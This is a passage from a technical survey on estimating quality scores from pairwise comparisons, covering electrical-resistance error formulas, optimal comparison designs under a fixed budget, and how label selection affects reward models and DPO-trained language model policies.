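Hendrickx and colleagues conjectured from these runs that Rank Centrality reaches the optimal rate for the relative error when k is large. It does, but only up to a factor that depends on b, and another example shows that this factor can't be removed.

In one example graph, A and B are excellent answers of quality 100, and the other answers, all of quality 1, form two groups of 2,000. The graph includes every pair within each group, A paired with everything in the first group, B paired with everything in the second, the pair A and B, and ten separate pairs that connect the groups. With v_ij ohms on each edge, the direct edge between A and B has a resistance of 4 ohms, while the route through the two groups has only about 0.5. Weighted least squares therefore puts most of the weight on the route through the groups. Rank Centrality puts 91% of the weight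 on the direct edge, because it gives too little weight to the ten connecting pairs, which are between poor answers. For large k, its relative error is 2.7 times that of weighted least squares. The ratio is 7.5 when A and B have quality 1,000, each group has 100,000 answers, and 100 pairs connect the groups.

The conjecture is therefore false if the constant must not depend on b, as in the 2020 theorem. The loss is small for the moderate skewness in most simulations.

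A second conjecture was that weighted least squares is also optimal for the error of each individual item. For large k this follows from the hand calculation, because the estimated weights approach the best ones and the variance for every pair approaches the Cramér–Rao bound. Hendrickx and colleagues suspected that Rank Centrality lacks this property, and the graph they constructed confirms this.

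Much less is settled for small k. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, studied random designs in which every pair has at least a probability p of being chosen, but an adversary may raise the probability of any pair. If the spectral gap of the ideal walk stays above a constant γ, and each item's probabilities are not too uneven, the largest error in any quality, relative to the highest quality, is at most of the order of

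(1/γ) · √(log n/(n·p·k)).

The theorem allows k as low as 5, but its constants are so large that, even with b = 1 and every pair compared, it applies only to sets of more than roughly 540,000 items.

The adversary can do damage in this analysis because an extra edge sometimes shrinks the gap. Lee and colleagues therefore propose reweighting the edges to restore the gap, and they report simulations in which this counteracts the adversary. In the resistance analysis, however, extra comparisons never increase Rank Centrality's error when k is large and the items are equally good, and reweighting can only lose information. Any benefit from reweighting must therefore come from small k or unequal qualities. For ordinary random graphs, Lee and colleagues cite earlier proofs that Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood both reach the optimal rate, with different constants.

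Hendrickx and colleagues also conjectured in 2020 that the rate determines how large k must be. For 100 equal answers with all pairs compared, Tr(L_γ†)/‖w‖² is about 0.04, so by this conjecture one comparison per pair (k = 1) should be plenty. Weighted least squares fails at k = 1, but maximum likelihood works, as the theorem of Han and colleagues guarantees for large complete graphs. The question is still open for long, thin graphs.

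### Maximum likelihood on larger graphs

In October 2026, Han and colleagues simulated maximum likelihood on much larger graphs. They kept each graph and its qualities fixed and generated 1,000 sets of answers, so the variation comes only from the judgements.

In the random designs, each chosen pair was compared once, and the scores were uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, which allows a skewness of up to 20. The simulations sampled 500 pairs for each number of items, from 2,048 to 16,384. The mean error of a pair rose in proportion to the square root of its resistance, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. In the 2019 runs, the error followed a 1/√k law. Here k = 1, and the error depends in a similar way on how many different opponents each item has.

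In another experiment, the prediction from resistance alone was wrong. Han and colleagues used the two items that share all their opponents and whose estimated difference is biased by about 3/(4k). They increased the number of opponents and let k grow at three different speeds.

| Comparisons per pair | Observed error | Error predicted from resistance alone |
|---|---|---|
| √n | n^(−1/2) | n^(−3/4) |
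| 0.1·n | n^(−1) | n^(−1) |
| n^(3/2) | n^(−5/4) | n^(−5/4) |

In the first row, the error falls by a factor of 4 when the number of items grows by a factor of 16, although we would expect a factor of 8 from the resistance. The bias dominates there because k grows too slowly.

Every graph in these papers except the tennis network was designed or drawn at random. Han and colleagues removed players with fewer than 20 matches, which left 1,076 players and 63,314 pairs who had played each other. The fitted qualities differed by a factor of up to 143, far more than in the other simulations. For 90 pairs from the lowest, middle and highest fifths of the resistance distribution, the simulated error again increased with the square root of the resistance.

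With v_ij taken into account, that square root was between 0.15 and 0.45 for the middle 90% of pairs. This corresponds to a mean error of 0.12 to 0.36 in the score difference, or about 3 to 9 percentage points in the win probability of two evenly matched players.

The number of matches per player ranged from 21 to 1,503, which explains much of the spread. In a well-connected graph, the resistance between two evenly matched players with d matches each is about 8/d. For d = 21, the square root of this is 0.62, close to the largest value in the network, 0.64. Match counts give a good estimate of resistance here because tennis players meet opponents from all over the network.

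## Design calculations: which pairs to compare with a fixed budget

The hand calculation used the same number of comparisons for every connected pair, which favours graphs with many edges. Someone paying for judgements instead has a fixed total budget N, and can choose which pairs to compare and how often.

### The smallest possible error

Let N_ij be the number of times people compare i with j, and use these numbers as the edge weights of a graph Laplacian with non-zero eigenvalues μ2, …, μn. For equal items and enough data, the hand calculation gives

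mean variance over all pairs = (8/(n − 1)) · (1/μ2 + … + 1/μn).

Each comparison adds 1 to two diagonal entries of the Laplacian, so the eigenvalues always add up to 2N, whichever pairs people compare. When n − 1 positive numbers have a fixed sum, their reciprocals have the smallest sum if the numbers are all equal. Here each would be 2N/(n − 1), so

**mean variance ≥ 4(n − 1)/N.**

The eigenvalues are equal only if people compare all pairs equally often, so only the complete graph attains the bound. Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, credit the core of this argument to Kiefer, who used it for experiments that test treatments in small blocks. Johnson and Walters (2022), in *Optimal Resistor Networks*, reach the same bound by averaging. If two circuits have the same total conductance, averaging their conductances edge by edge gives a circuit whose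 average resistance is no higher than the mean of theirs. Averaging a plan over all relabellings of the items therefore never makes it worse, and gives every pair equal weight.

### One hundred equal items

Suppose we want the score difference between two of 100 equally good answers to have a standard deviation of 0.2, calculated as the square root of the mean variance. This is about 5 percentage points in win probability. The bound requires at least 4 · 99/0.04 = 9,900 comparisons, or two for each of the 4,950 pairs. In a star, R_avg is 1.98 ohms, so each of the 99 pairs needs 4 · 1.98/0.04 = 198 comparisons, or 19,602 in all. The table gives the same calculation for other plans, each of which splits its comparisons equally among the pairs it uses.

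| Plan for 100 equal items | Pairs compared | Comparisons needed | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 4,950 | 9,900 | 1 |
| Two halves, all pairs between them | 2,500 | 9,950 | 1.005 |
| Random graph, ten neighbours each | 500 | about 11,000 | 1.1 |
| Ten reference items, each compared with the other 90 | 900 | 16,400 | 1.7 |
| Star | 99 | 19,600 | 2.0 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 180 | 24,500 | 2.5 |
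| Two groups of 50, joined by one pair | 2,451 | 138,000 | 14 |
| Ring | 100 | 168,000 | 17 |
| Chain | 99 | 333,000 | 34 |

The plan with two groups does badly mainly because only one comparison in 2,451 is between the pair that connects them. If people compare that pair about 900 times and every other pair about six times, the total number of comparisons falls from 138,000 to 16,300. Spreading those 900 comparisons over many connecting pairs would be better still, because with only one connecting pair, an error that all annotators share about it would shift the estimates for a whole group.

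For 990 judgements of 100 answers, the same formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 for the line of neighbours and 0.89 for the single reference answer, with ten comparisons per pair in both plans. With 990 different random pairs judged once each, the standard deviation is about 0.66, and no plan can get below 0.63. These figures are somewhat too low, because the formula assumes more data than 990 judgements provide, but the order of the plans is clear.

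### Why a sparse random graph is nearly as good

In a large random graph where every item has α neighbours, short loops are rare, so the surroundings of an item look like a tree. Current leaving the item first spreads over α edges, then over α(α − 1), then over α(α − 1)², and so on. Johnson and Walters add up the resistances of these layers:

1/α + 1/(α(α − 1)) + 1/(α(α − 1)²) + … = (α − 1)/(α(α − 2)).

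The resistance between two typical items is twice this. With ten neighbours it is 0.225 ohms, nearly all of it from the edges at the two items. For large n, the budget needed is (α − 1)/(α − 2) times the minimum, which is 2 for three neighbours, 1.125 for ten and 1.06 for twenty. Johnson and Walters also prove a lower bound for all graphs, which implies that the multiple is at least 1.11 for any graph with an average of ten neighbours. A better graph with that many pairs could therefore reduce the budget by only about 1%.

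The required budget grows in proportion to the number of items, n, not n², because each item must take part in about 200 comparisons to reach a standard deviation of 0.2, however many items there are. For 1,000 items the minimum is 99,900 comparisons, a fifth of the number of pairs. A random graph with ten neighbours per item reaches the target with about 112,000 comparisons.

Shah and colleagues use their error bounds for maximum likelihood to recommend graphs. They call a graph optimal if its worst-case total squared error is of order n²/N, the smallest possible order. The optimal graphs include the complete graph, the star, complete bipartite graphs (two sets of items with every pair between the sets) and expanders with a constant number of neighbours per item. An expander is a sparse graph without bottlenecks, and random graphs with a few neighbours per item are usually expanders. For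 small budgets they prefer an expander with few neighbours per item, because the complete graph needs at least n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to cover every pair once. The chain, the ring and two groups joined by one pair are not optimal, since their error is at least of order n³/N. In simulations with Thurstone's model, the complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, even for qualities chosen to be hardest for those graphs.

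Their bounds could not settle two cases, the two-dimensional grid and the hypercube. The resistance formula settles both for large k. In a hypercube with 1,024 items, each item has a ten-digit binary label, and people compare items whose labels differ in one digit. This design needs only 15% more comparisons than the minimum, and the excess shrinks as the hypercube grows. For a grid, the ratio of comparisons needed to the minimum grows like log n, so large grids are not optimal.

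### Three definitions of the best design

So far the best plan has been the one with the smallest mean variance. Statisticians call such a plan A-optimal, and Bailey and Cameron compare this criterion with two others. All three depend on the eigenvalues of the Laplacian:

| Criterion | What the design optimizes | Meaning for the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A-optimal | smallest sum of reciprocals, 1/λ2 + … + 1/λn | smallest average resistance and mean variance |
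| E-optimal | largest λ2 | greatest precision for the least certain pattern of score differences |
| D-optimal | largest product, λ2 · … · λn | smallest volume of the joint confidence region |

The product in the last row equals n times the number of spanning trees, by Kirchhoff's theorem. A spanning tree is a set of n − 1 edges that connects all the items.

The complete graph is best by all three criteria. When people can compare only a few different pairs, the best graph by one criterion can be very different from the best by another. Suppose there are as many pairs as items, and each pair is compared the same number of times. A connected graph with this many pairs contains exactly one loop, and its number of spanning trees equals the length of that loop. The D-optimal design has the most spanning trees, so it is always a ring of all the items. Bailey and Cameron show that the ring is A-optimal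 only up to eight items. With 13 or more items, the A-optimal design is a triangle with all the other items attached to one corner, which is nearly a star. The same graph is E-optimal with six or more items.

For 100 items, the triangle with attached items would need about 19,700 comparisons to reach a standard deviation of 0.2, while the ring would need 168,000. With 99 distinct pairs instead of 100, the D-criterion gives every connected plan the same score, because each plan is then a tree and has exactly one spanning tree. The chain and the star score equally, although the chain needs 17 times as many comparisons as the star to reach the same standard deviation.

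Statisticians were slow to accept these results. In agricultural experiments, which typically repeated each treatment three or four times, the best designs had used all treatments about equally often. When Jones and Eccleston found near-stars by computer search for 10 to 12 treatments, some readers assumed the program had an error. In 2001, geneticists found the same designs, also by computer search, and did not cite the earlier work.

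With more pairs, the criteria mostly agree on which graphs are best. For eight items with three neighbours each, the A- and D-criteria choose the same best and second-best graphs. The E-criterion still penalizes sparse graphs much more heavily. In a random graph with ten neighbours per item, λ2 is only about 4, compared with about 10 when the same number of comparisons is spread over all pairs, but the mean variance is only about a tenth higher. The A-criterion is therefore the better choice when the goal is accurate scores on average.

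### Adding comparisons to an existing dataset

The E-criterion is useful for finding weak points in existing data. In *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, Osting, Brune and Osher (2012) study which comparisons to add. Finding the best whole number of comparisons for each pair is intractable for large graphs, so they add comparisons one at a time. At each step, they compute the eigenvector for λ2 and add a comparison between the two items whose entries differ most.

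A test of this method used film ratings from Yahoo users, counting the difference between one user's ratings of two films as a comparison. This gave 8.3 million comparisons among 2,367 films. λ2 was 154, far below the upper limit of about 7,000. Adding 832 comparisons chosen by the method, or 0.01% of the data, raised λ2 to 333. Adding the same number of random comparisons made no visible difference.

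Average accuracy must have improved much less than this doubling suggests. The eigenvalues add up to 16.6 million, so their reciprocals add up to at least 0.34, while 1/λ2 was 0.0065. The weakest pattern therefore accounted for less than 2% of the mean variance. Some single comparisons raised λ2 by about 1, which is possible only if one or two films make up at least half of the pattern. The method was evidently improving the scores of a few poorly connected films. The 832 comparisons are worth making if those films matter, but they hardly change the other films' scores.

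Osting and colleagues also studied American college football, where teams mostly play within their own conference. They recommend more games between conferences, which adds edges across the bottlenecks without lengthening the season.

### Items of unequal quality

When one item in a pair is much better than the other, v_ij is larger, so each comparison gives less information about the score difference. The best design therefore depends on the very qualities the comparisons are meant to measure. Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), in *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model*, worked out the D-optimal designs for three items and found that the structure of these designs changes substantially with the items' qualities.

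A classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz gives a test for whether a design is D-optimal. Let V_ij be the variance of the estimated score difference between i and j under the design. The design is D-optimal exactly when

V_ij/v_ij ≤ (n − 1)/N for every pair,

with equality for the pairs that people compare. The ratio is large when the difference is still uncertain and the contest is nearly even. It also shows where to spend the next comparison, because the determinant grows most if people compare the pair with the largest ratio.

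For three items, the test implies that the plan should never compare the best directly with the worst if v_13 ≥ v_12 + v_23. If each item is r times as good as the next, this condition holds when r is at least about 2.9. With qualities of 100, 10 and 1, comparing only neighbours gives a mean variance of 32/N. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all three pairs gives 41/N, so the even plan needs 28% more comparisons for the same accuracy.

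Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, proved that every D-optimal design with the fewest possible pairs is a chain. The chain is still a poor choice for chatbot answers, because it is D-optimal only when items differ enormously in quality. If the items are evenly spaced in score, the best of ten must be about 14,000 times as good as the worst, and the best of 100 about 10^46 times as good. In less extreme cases the optimal design uses more pairs. Simulations in *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) suggest that its graph is usually decomposable, which means that in every loop of four or more items, at least two items that are not adjacent in the loop are also compared directly.

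Since the qualities are unknown at the start, one option is to choose a design that does reasonably well whatever they are. Graßhoff and Schwabe's preprint *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* proposes maximin efficient designs, which maximize the worst efficiency over all possible qualities. Comparing all pairs equally often is also fairly safe if the skewness b is moderate. No v_ij is below 4, so the bound 4(n − 1)/N also holds for unequal items, and this even design is at most (b + 1/b + 2)/4 times worse than the best design. With b = 10, this factor is 3.0.

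The other way is to choose pairs in stages. Kahle and colleagues suggest a small screening experiment, whose estimates may show which design is optimal. Later comparisons can then concentrate on uncertain, evenly matched pairs. *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (Glickman and Jensen) develops a method that uses prior information in this way, with sports tournaments as a main application. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) tests pair selection on language models. With b = 10, even perfect knowledge of the qualities would save at most two thirds of the comparisons that the even design needs. For the tennis players, whose fitted qualities differed by a factor of up to 143, the limit is 97%. Choosing pairs in stages is therefore most useful when the items' qualities vary widely, though the earlier error bounds assume a graph fixed in advance.

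### The objection to the star

The star needs only twice the minimum budget and is easy to organize because annotators compare every answer with the same reference. Its accuracy depends on which answer is the reference. If the reference is ten times as good as each of the other answers, each edge has a resistance of 12.1 ohms instead of 4, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 19,600 to about 59,000.

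A more serious problem is that the star relies entirely on the BTL model to compare the other answers with each other. The star has no loops, so the model can fit any set of win ratios exactly, and we can never use the data to show that the model is wrong.

*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies estimation without a formula that links win probabilities to scores. It assumes only that the items have a true order and that an item's chance of winning never falls when its opponent is replaced by a worse one. These assumptions allow a case called noisy sorting, in which the better item wins with the same probability, say 80%, however much better it is. An answer's win rate against the reference then shows only whether it is better or worse than the reference. If the reference is the best answer, all the others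 lose to it equally often, and no number of comparisons with it can put them in order.

Their theorem generalizes this example. Let a be the size of the largest set of items in which nobody compares any two members. Put these items at the top of the true order, then reverse their order among themselves. Every comparison that people make has the same win probability as before, so unlimited data cannot distinguish the two orders. In the worst case, the mean squared error of the estimated win probabilities is therefore at least

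a(a − 1)/(4n²),

however often people compare each pair. For a star of 100 items, a is 99 and the bound is 0.243. Declaring every contest even would give an error of at most 0.248, so in the worst case the star's data are almost worthless.

For the chain, the ring and the plan with two halves, a is 50 and the bound is 0.061, or a typical error of 25 percentage points. A similar argument applies to two large sets with no comparisons between them, and gives about the same bound for two groups joined by a single pair. The plan with two halves is almost perfect under the BTL model, so its advantage depends on the model being right.

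The same problem affects sparse random graphs. If items have d neighbours on average, a is at least n/(d + 1), so the worst-case error cannot shrink to zero as n grows unless d grows too. With an average of ten neighbours, this argument gives a lower bound of 4.5 percentage points on the typical error, but the true minimum may be higher.

These results assume the worst possible placement of items in the graph. Pananjady and colleagues also analysed random placement. For noisy sorting, they rank the items by the share of comparisons each has won, then estimate the common win probability. The mean squared error is at most on the order of the average of 1/√d_i, where d_i is the number of neighbours of item i. A similar bound holds for their more general model with two independent random placements, and in simulations one placement worked about as well.

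With random assignment, estimates can be accurate even when the items are split into two groups with no comparisons between them, although the BTL model cannot place such groups relative to each other. Each group is a random sample of all the items, so an item near the top of its group is probably near the top overall. Random assignment does not make the star, the chain or the ring accurate, because most of their items have only one or two neighbours, and a win rate against so few opponents is weak evidence of an item's overall rank.

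## Theory of reward models: how comparison error reaches the trained model

Most of the error bounds so far require a connected comparison graph. Annotators normally compare only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model's comparison graph has at least one separate piece per prompt, and adding more of these labels doesn't connect the pieces.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding 5 to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes none of the win probabilities. Comparisons therefore can't reveal such an offset, but this does little harm, because a language model only has to choose between answers to the same prompt. A reward model's shared parameters link the answers to different prompts, and these parameters replace the individual scores in the error formulas.

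### From items to features

In the simplest reward model, a fixed network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of d numbers, the features φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them. According to Liu and colleagues, the final layer provides 768 features in the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features in each labelled pair, z = φ(x, y_1) − φ(x, y_2).

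A label on a pair with win probability p adds p(1 − p)·zzᵀ, or zzᵀ/v, to the information matrix M. With enough labels, the estimated reward difference between any two answers has variance

**zᵀM⁻¹z**,

where z is their feature difference. If every answer has its own feature, z is e_i − e_j and M is k·L_v, so the formula gives R_ij/k (with a pseudoinverse, as before). It is therefore the feature version of resistance.

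Suppose each answer has two features, its length in hundreds of words and the number of sources it cites. Annotators compare one pair of answers for each of three prompts, judging each pair 100 times, and they prefer each answer about half the time.

| Prompt | How the first answer differs from the second | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words longer | (1, 0) |
| 2 | one more source | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 100 words longer and one more source | (1, 1) |

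Each label contributes zzᵀ/4, so

```
M = 25 · [ 2  1 ]        M⁻¹ = (1/75) · [  2  -1 ]
         [ 1  2 ]                       [ -1   2 ]
```

The variance for the pair in prompt 2 is 2/75, about 0.027. Without the labels for prompt 2, it would be 0.08, the sum of the variances for the other two pairs. These values match the hand calculation for a triangle and for two edges in series, respectively. The six answers form three disconnected edges, but the shared weights make these edges as informative as a triangle.

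Features can also have a bottleneck, when they change in nearly the same proportion in every labelled pair. Suppose annotators judge only two pairs, 100 times each. In both pairs the longer answer cites one more source, and it is 100 words longer in the first pair and 90 words longer in the second. The estimated value of one extra source is then ten times the second reward difference minus nine times the first. This estimate has a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 0.2 for the reward difference in each labelled pair. Another 100 labels on a pair that differs only in length would reduce the estimate's standard deviation to 0.24.

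A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, has the same value for both responses in a within-prompt pair. Its weight can't be determined from these pairs, however many are labeled, so the prompts' offsets remain unknown.

### How many labels a linear reward model needs

The values of zᵀM⁻¹z/v add up to d over all N labels, just as the resistances of the edges in a connected graph add up to n − 1. For nearly even pairs, the mean variance over the labelled pairs is therefore 4d/N. Reaching a standard deviation of 0.2 requires 100 labels per feature, or about 410,000 for 4,096 features, regardless of the number of prompts.

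*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives d/N as the minimax rate for this measure and shows that the rate falls to (s/N)·log(d/s) if only s of the d features affect preferences. With 100 relevant features out of 4,096, the rate is about 11 times lower, ignoring constants.

Trying every possible set of s features would take far too long. A practical alternative adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero. Yao and colleagues prove a rate of (s/N)·log d for this method if the labelled pairs distinguish the relevant features well enough. Without that condition, they prove only the square root of this rate.

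Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on Llama-3.2-1B. It raised accuracy by at least 3% when they froze the network and trained only the 2,048 weights of a final layer, and by 0.9% when they trained the whole network. With the network frozen, the penalty kept about 92 weights on one dataset with 800 labels and about 154 with 3,200, so the tests don't establish that a small, fixed set of features determines preferences.

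For a single pair, a theorem that Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, quote from earlier work bounds the error by

2.4 · √(zᵀM⁻¹z · log(2(2 + m)/δ)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of distinct feature differences among the labelled pairs. However, the theorem applies only if zᵀM⁻¹z is below about 1/(115d) for every labelled pair. Since its mean over the labels is at least 4d/N, this takes more than 459·d² labels, or 7.7 billion for 4,096 features. As with the earlier theorems for items, the form of the bound is more useful than its threshold.

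Zhao and Jun also point out that if only the order of two answers matters, the error has to be small relative to the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many labels as a gap of 1. This overstates how many labels policy training needs, because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers loses little reward.

Real reward models are not linear in fixed features. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network on top of fixed features converges to the true reward differences, but their bound on the error shrinks only like N^(−a/(a + d)), ignoring logarithms, where N is the number of labels and d is the number of features. The exponent a is larger when the reward function is smoother and lopsided comparisons are rarer. With a = 4 and d = 4,096, halving the bound would take more than 10^308 times as many labels. If neural reward models learn from realistic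 amounts of data, human preferences must have much more structure than smoothness.

### Pairs unlike the labelled ones

The average error over labelled pairs is a poor guide to the error on other pairs, as the example with length and sources shows. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe this risk with a quantity they call connectivity. Connectivity is low if the model can represent two reward functions that nearly agree on the labelled pairs but disagree on the answers used for testing. For separate items, it is equivalent to λ2 of the comparison graph, and for linear reward models it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

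Pukdee and colleagues' error bound divides by connectivity, so it has the same weakness as the spectral-gap bounds. In simulations with 16 items, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
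|---|---|---|
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |

The two datasets with low connectivity gave the lowest accuracy, but four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between them. The authors attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to larger reward differences. UltraFeedback also had the advantage that its training and test pairs came from the same source.

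### Comparing answers across prompts

The BTL likelihood doesn't require the two answers to address the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues argue that annotators should compare across prompts. Average rewards differ between prompts, so answers to different prompts tend to have larger reward gaps, and annotators order them correctly more often. For example, if the rewards of answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1, annotators who follow the BTL model label 67.5% of random pairs correctly. If the prompts' average rewards also vary, with variance 3, these annotators label 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that the advantage holds for a broad class of reward distributions.

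A label that is more often correct can carry less information, because a fully predictable outcome provides none. For the weight of a single feature, a label's information is proportional to Δ²·p(1 − p), where Δ is the reward gap that the feature causes and p is the probability that the better answer wins. This is largest at a gap of 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time, and less than a seventh as large at a gap of 0.5. Near-duplicate answers therefore make poor training pairs for a reward model, although evenly matched pairs are the most informative when every item has its own score.

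Sun and colleagues tested the idea with 40,000 simulated labels per run, two datasets and six language models. They judged each reward model by the quality of the answer it picked out of 500. Cross-prompt labels gave better results, and the gain was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. The gain mostly disappeared when they paired the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt. Random pairs were more like the similar-quality pairs than the best-and-worst pairs.

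The annotators in these tests were existing reward models, which put all answers on one scale by construction. People may find it much harder to say whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law. Some of the information in cross-prompt labels also goes to estimating the prompts' offsets, which the policy does not need. In the extreme case where every answer has its own score, a single comparison between answers to two different prompts does not lower the resistance between any two answers to the same prompt.

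### From reward error to policy error

Developers usually train the policy π to earn a high average reward while staying close to the starting model π_0. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_0, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relation in reverse. It treats β·log(π(y | x)/π_0(y | x)) as the reward of an answer, since the prompt's offset cancels in every pair, and fits the policy's parameters to the labels with the BTL likelihood.

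In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma define the loss of a trained policy as its shortfall from the best policy on this objective. The loss equals β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the best one. For a small parameter error Δ, it is approximately (β/2)·ΔᵀIΔ, where I is the policy's Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the answer probabilities react to each parameter. The covariance of Δ is of order Σ†/N. The design matrix Σ is the average of ggᵀ over the labelled pairs, where g is the gradient of the pair's implied reward difference. The theorem is

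**c · tr(IΣ†)/N ≤ loss ≤ C · tr(IΣ†)/N**,

where c and C depend only on constants in the assumptions. (The paper writes n for the number of labels, N.) The upper bound holds for DPO with high probability once N is large enough. The lower bound holds for every estimator within the same family of policies, on average over a prior distribution of possible truths.

### The resistance that counts

The theorem does not mention resistance, but the following derivation connects the two. Take one prompt with n candidate answers and one parameter per answer, and let π_i be the probability of answer i under the best policy. Han, Goyal and Ma show that in this case Σ is β² times a graph Laplacian, with each edge weighted by its share of the labels, and that I = diag(π) − ππᵀ. This second matrix can be split into pairs:

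I = Σ π_i·π_j·(e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)ᵀ, summed over all pairs i < j.

Multiplying each term by the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian and taking the trace gives a resistance. With k comparisons for each connected pair,

**tr(IΣ†)/N = (1/(β²·k)) · Σ π_i·π_j·R_ij.**

The loss therefore depends on the resistance between answers that the trained policy will give. If two answers are so poor that the policy almost never gives either, an error in the estimated difference in their quality adds almost nothing to the loss.

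The hand calculation also shows that, for large k, the expected loss is about (1/(2βk))·Σ π_i·π_j·R_ij, where R_ij is computed with a resistance of v_ij ohms on each edge. Training a separate reward model and then optimizing perfectly against it gives the same loss, because with one parameter per answer both methods produce the same policy. If the starting model gives all answers equally often and β is 1/2, then π_i is proportional to w_i², and the expected loss equals the squared relative error from the earlier proofs.

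Suppose a starting model gives 100 answers equally often and β is 0.1. Answers A and B each beat any of the other 98 about 65% of the time, and A is very slightly better than B. The best policy then gives A half the time, B 40% of the time and the other 98 answers 10% of the time in total. The pair A and B has 68% of the weight in the sum.

Drawing pairs in proportion to π_i·π_j, which gives that pair 68% of the labels, produces exactly the same trace as comparing all pairs equally often, because the other 98 scores become very uncertain. A better plan compares each of the other 98 items with both A and B, equally often. These comparisons also link A and B indirectly through each of the 98 items. For large N, this plan's loss is about 2.7 times smaller than that of comparing all pairs equally often.

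Nobody knows A and B before labelling, so Han, Goyal and Ma calculate the design from the starting model. They prove that the resulting trace is within a constant factor of the best possible, and the constant depends on how far the starting model's parameters are from the best policy's. In this example the starting model treats all answers alike, so their method would choose the even plan. It can do better than the even plan when the starting model favours some answers.

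For linear models with many prompts, the trace is proportional to the average feature resistance between two answers that the policy draws independently for the same prompt. If annotators label pairs drawn this way, the trace is at most d/(2β²) and the loss is of order d/N. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) cites a lower bound of the same order for linear reward models.

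### Assumptions that neural networks strain

Han, Goyal and Ma assume that the labels follow the BTL model with a single true reward. If the labels don't follow this model, collecting more of them still reduces the noise, but the estimates converge to the wrong probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit approaches the BTL model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. The choice of pairs therefore affects both what the model converges to and how fast. In one of their simulations with 131,072 labels, the mean error in win probability was 2.8 percentage points when the BTL model held and 6.6 when it did not.

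The theorem also assumes that some parameter setting produces the best policy exactly. This holds automatically when each answer has its own parameter, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so correcting one answer can make another worse. For nonlinear models, the theorem also requires that only one parameter setting minimizes the expected DPO loss. Neural networks usually violate this, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the output.

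Coverage means that the labelled pairs vary in every direction that comparisons could determine. As stated, the theorem also requires the candidate answers to each prompt to differ in all these directions, which takes at least d + 1 candidates per prompt for d features. Diversity across all prompts together would probably be enough, because the Fisher matrix is an average over prompts.

Finally, N must be large enough. For one parameter per answer, the published condition is

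N ≥ (16/λ2) · log((n − 1)/δ),

where λ2 belongs to the Laplacian with edges weighted by their share of the labels. The spectral gap therefore returns as a condition on the number of labels, although the loss itself follows the resistance. For 100 answers and δ = 0.05, this is about 6,000 labels if annotators compare all pairs equally often, and 12 million if they compare only neighbours on a line. A small β raises the practical requirement further. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.2 in a reward difference changes the odds between two answers by a factor of seven, which is too much for the quadratic approximation.

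For nonlinear policies, the threshold grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With seven billion trainable parameters and a proportionality constant of one, the threshold would be seven billion labels, far more than anyone collects. The authors acknowledge that their assumptions may hold only approximately for large neural policies. For such models, the trace is a heuristic for choosing pairs, and its usefulness depends on whether it works in experiments.

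## Experiments on choosing which preference pairs to label

Researchers have trained models on equal numbers of labels to compare the trace heuristic with several other rules for choosing pairs.

### An optimized design against simple rules

Han, Goyal and Ma began with simulations in which their theory holds exactly. In the simplest one, every answer has its own score, the starting policy gives some answers much more often than others, and the true rewards differ only slightly. They compared four ways of drawing pairs:

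- the design with the smallest trace, calculated from the true parameters;
- the same design, calculated from the starting policy;
- uniform sampling over all pairs;
- drawing both answers according to how often the starting policy gives them.

The first two designs had the smallest losses and did almost equally well, so knowing the true parameters added little. Uniform sampling improved as the budget grew but needed more labels. Policy-weighted sampling did badly and hardly improved. The designs ranked similarly in a second simulation, where prompts and answers had features and the reward was a linear function of those features.

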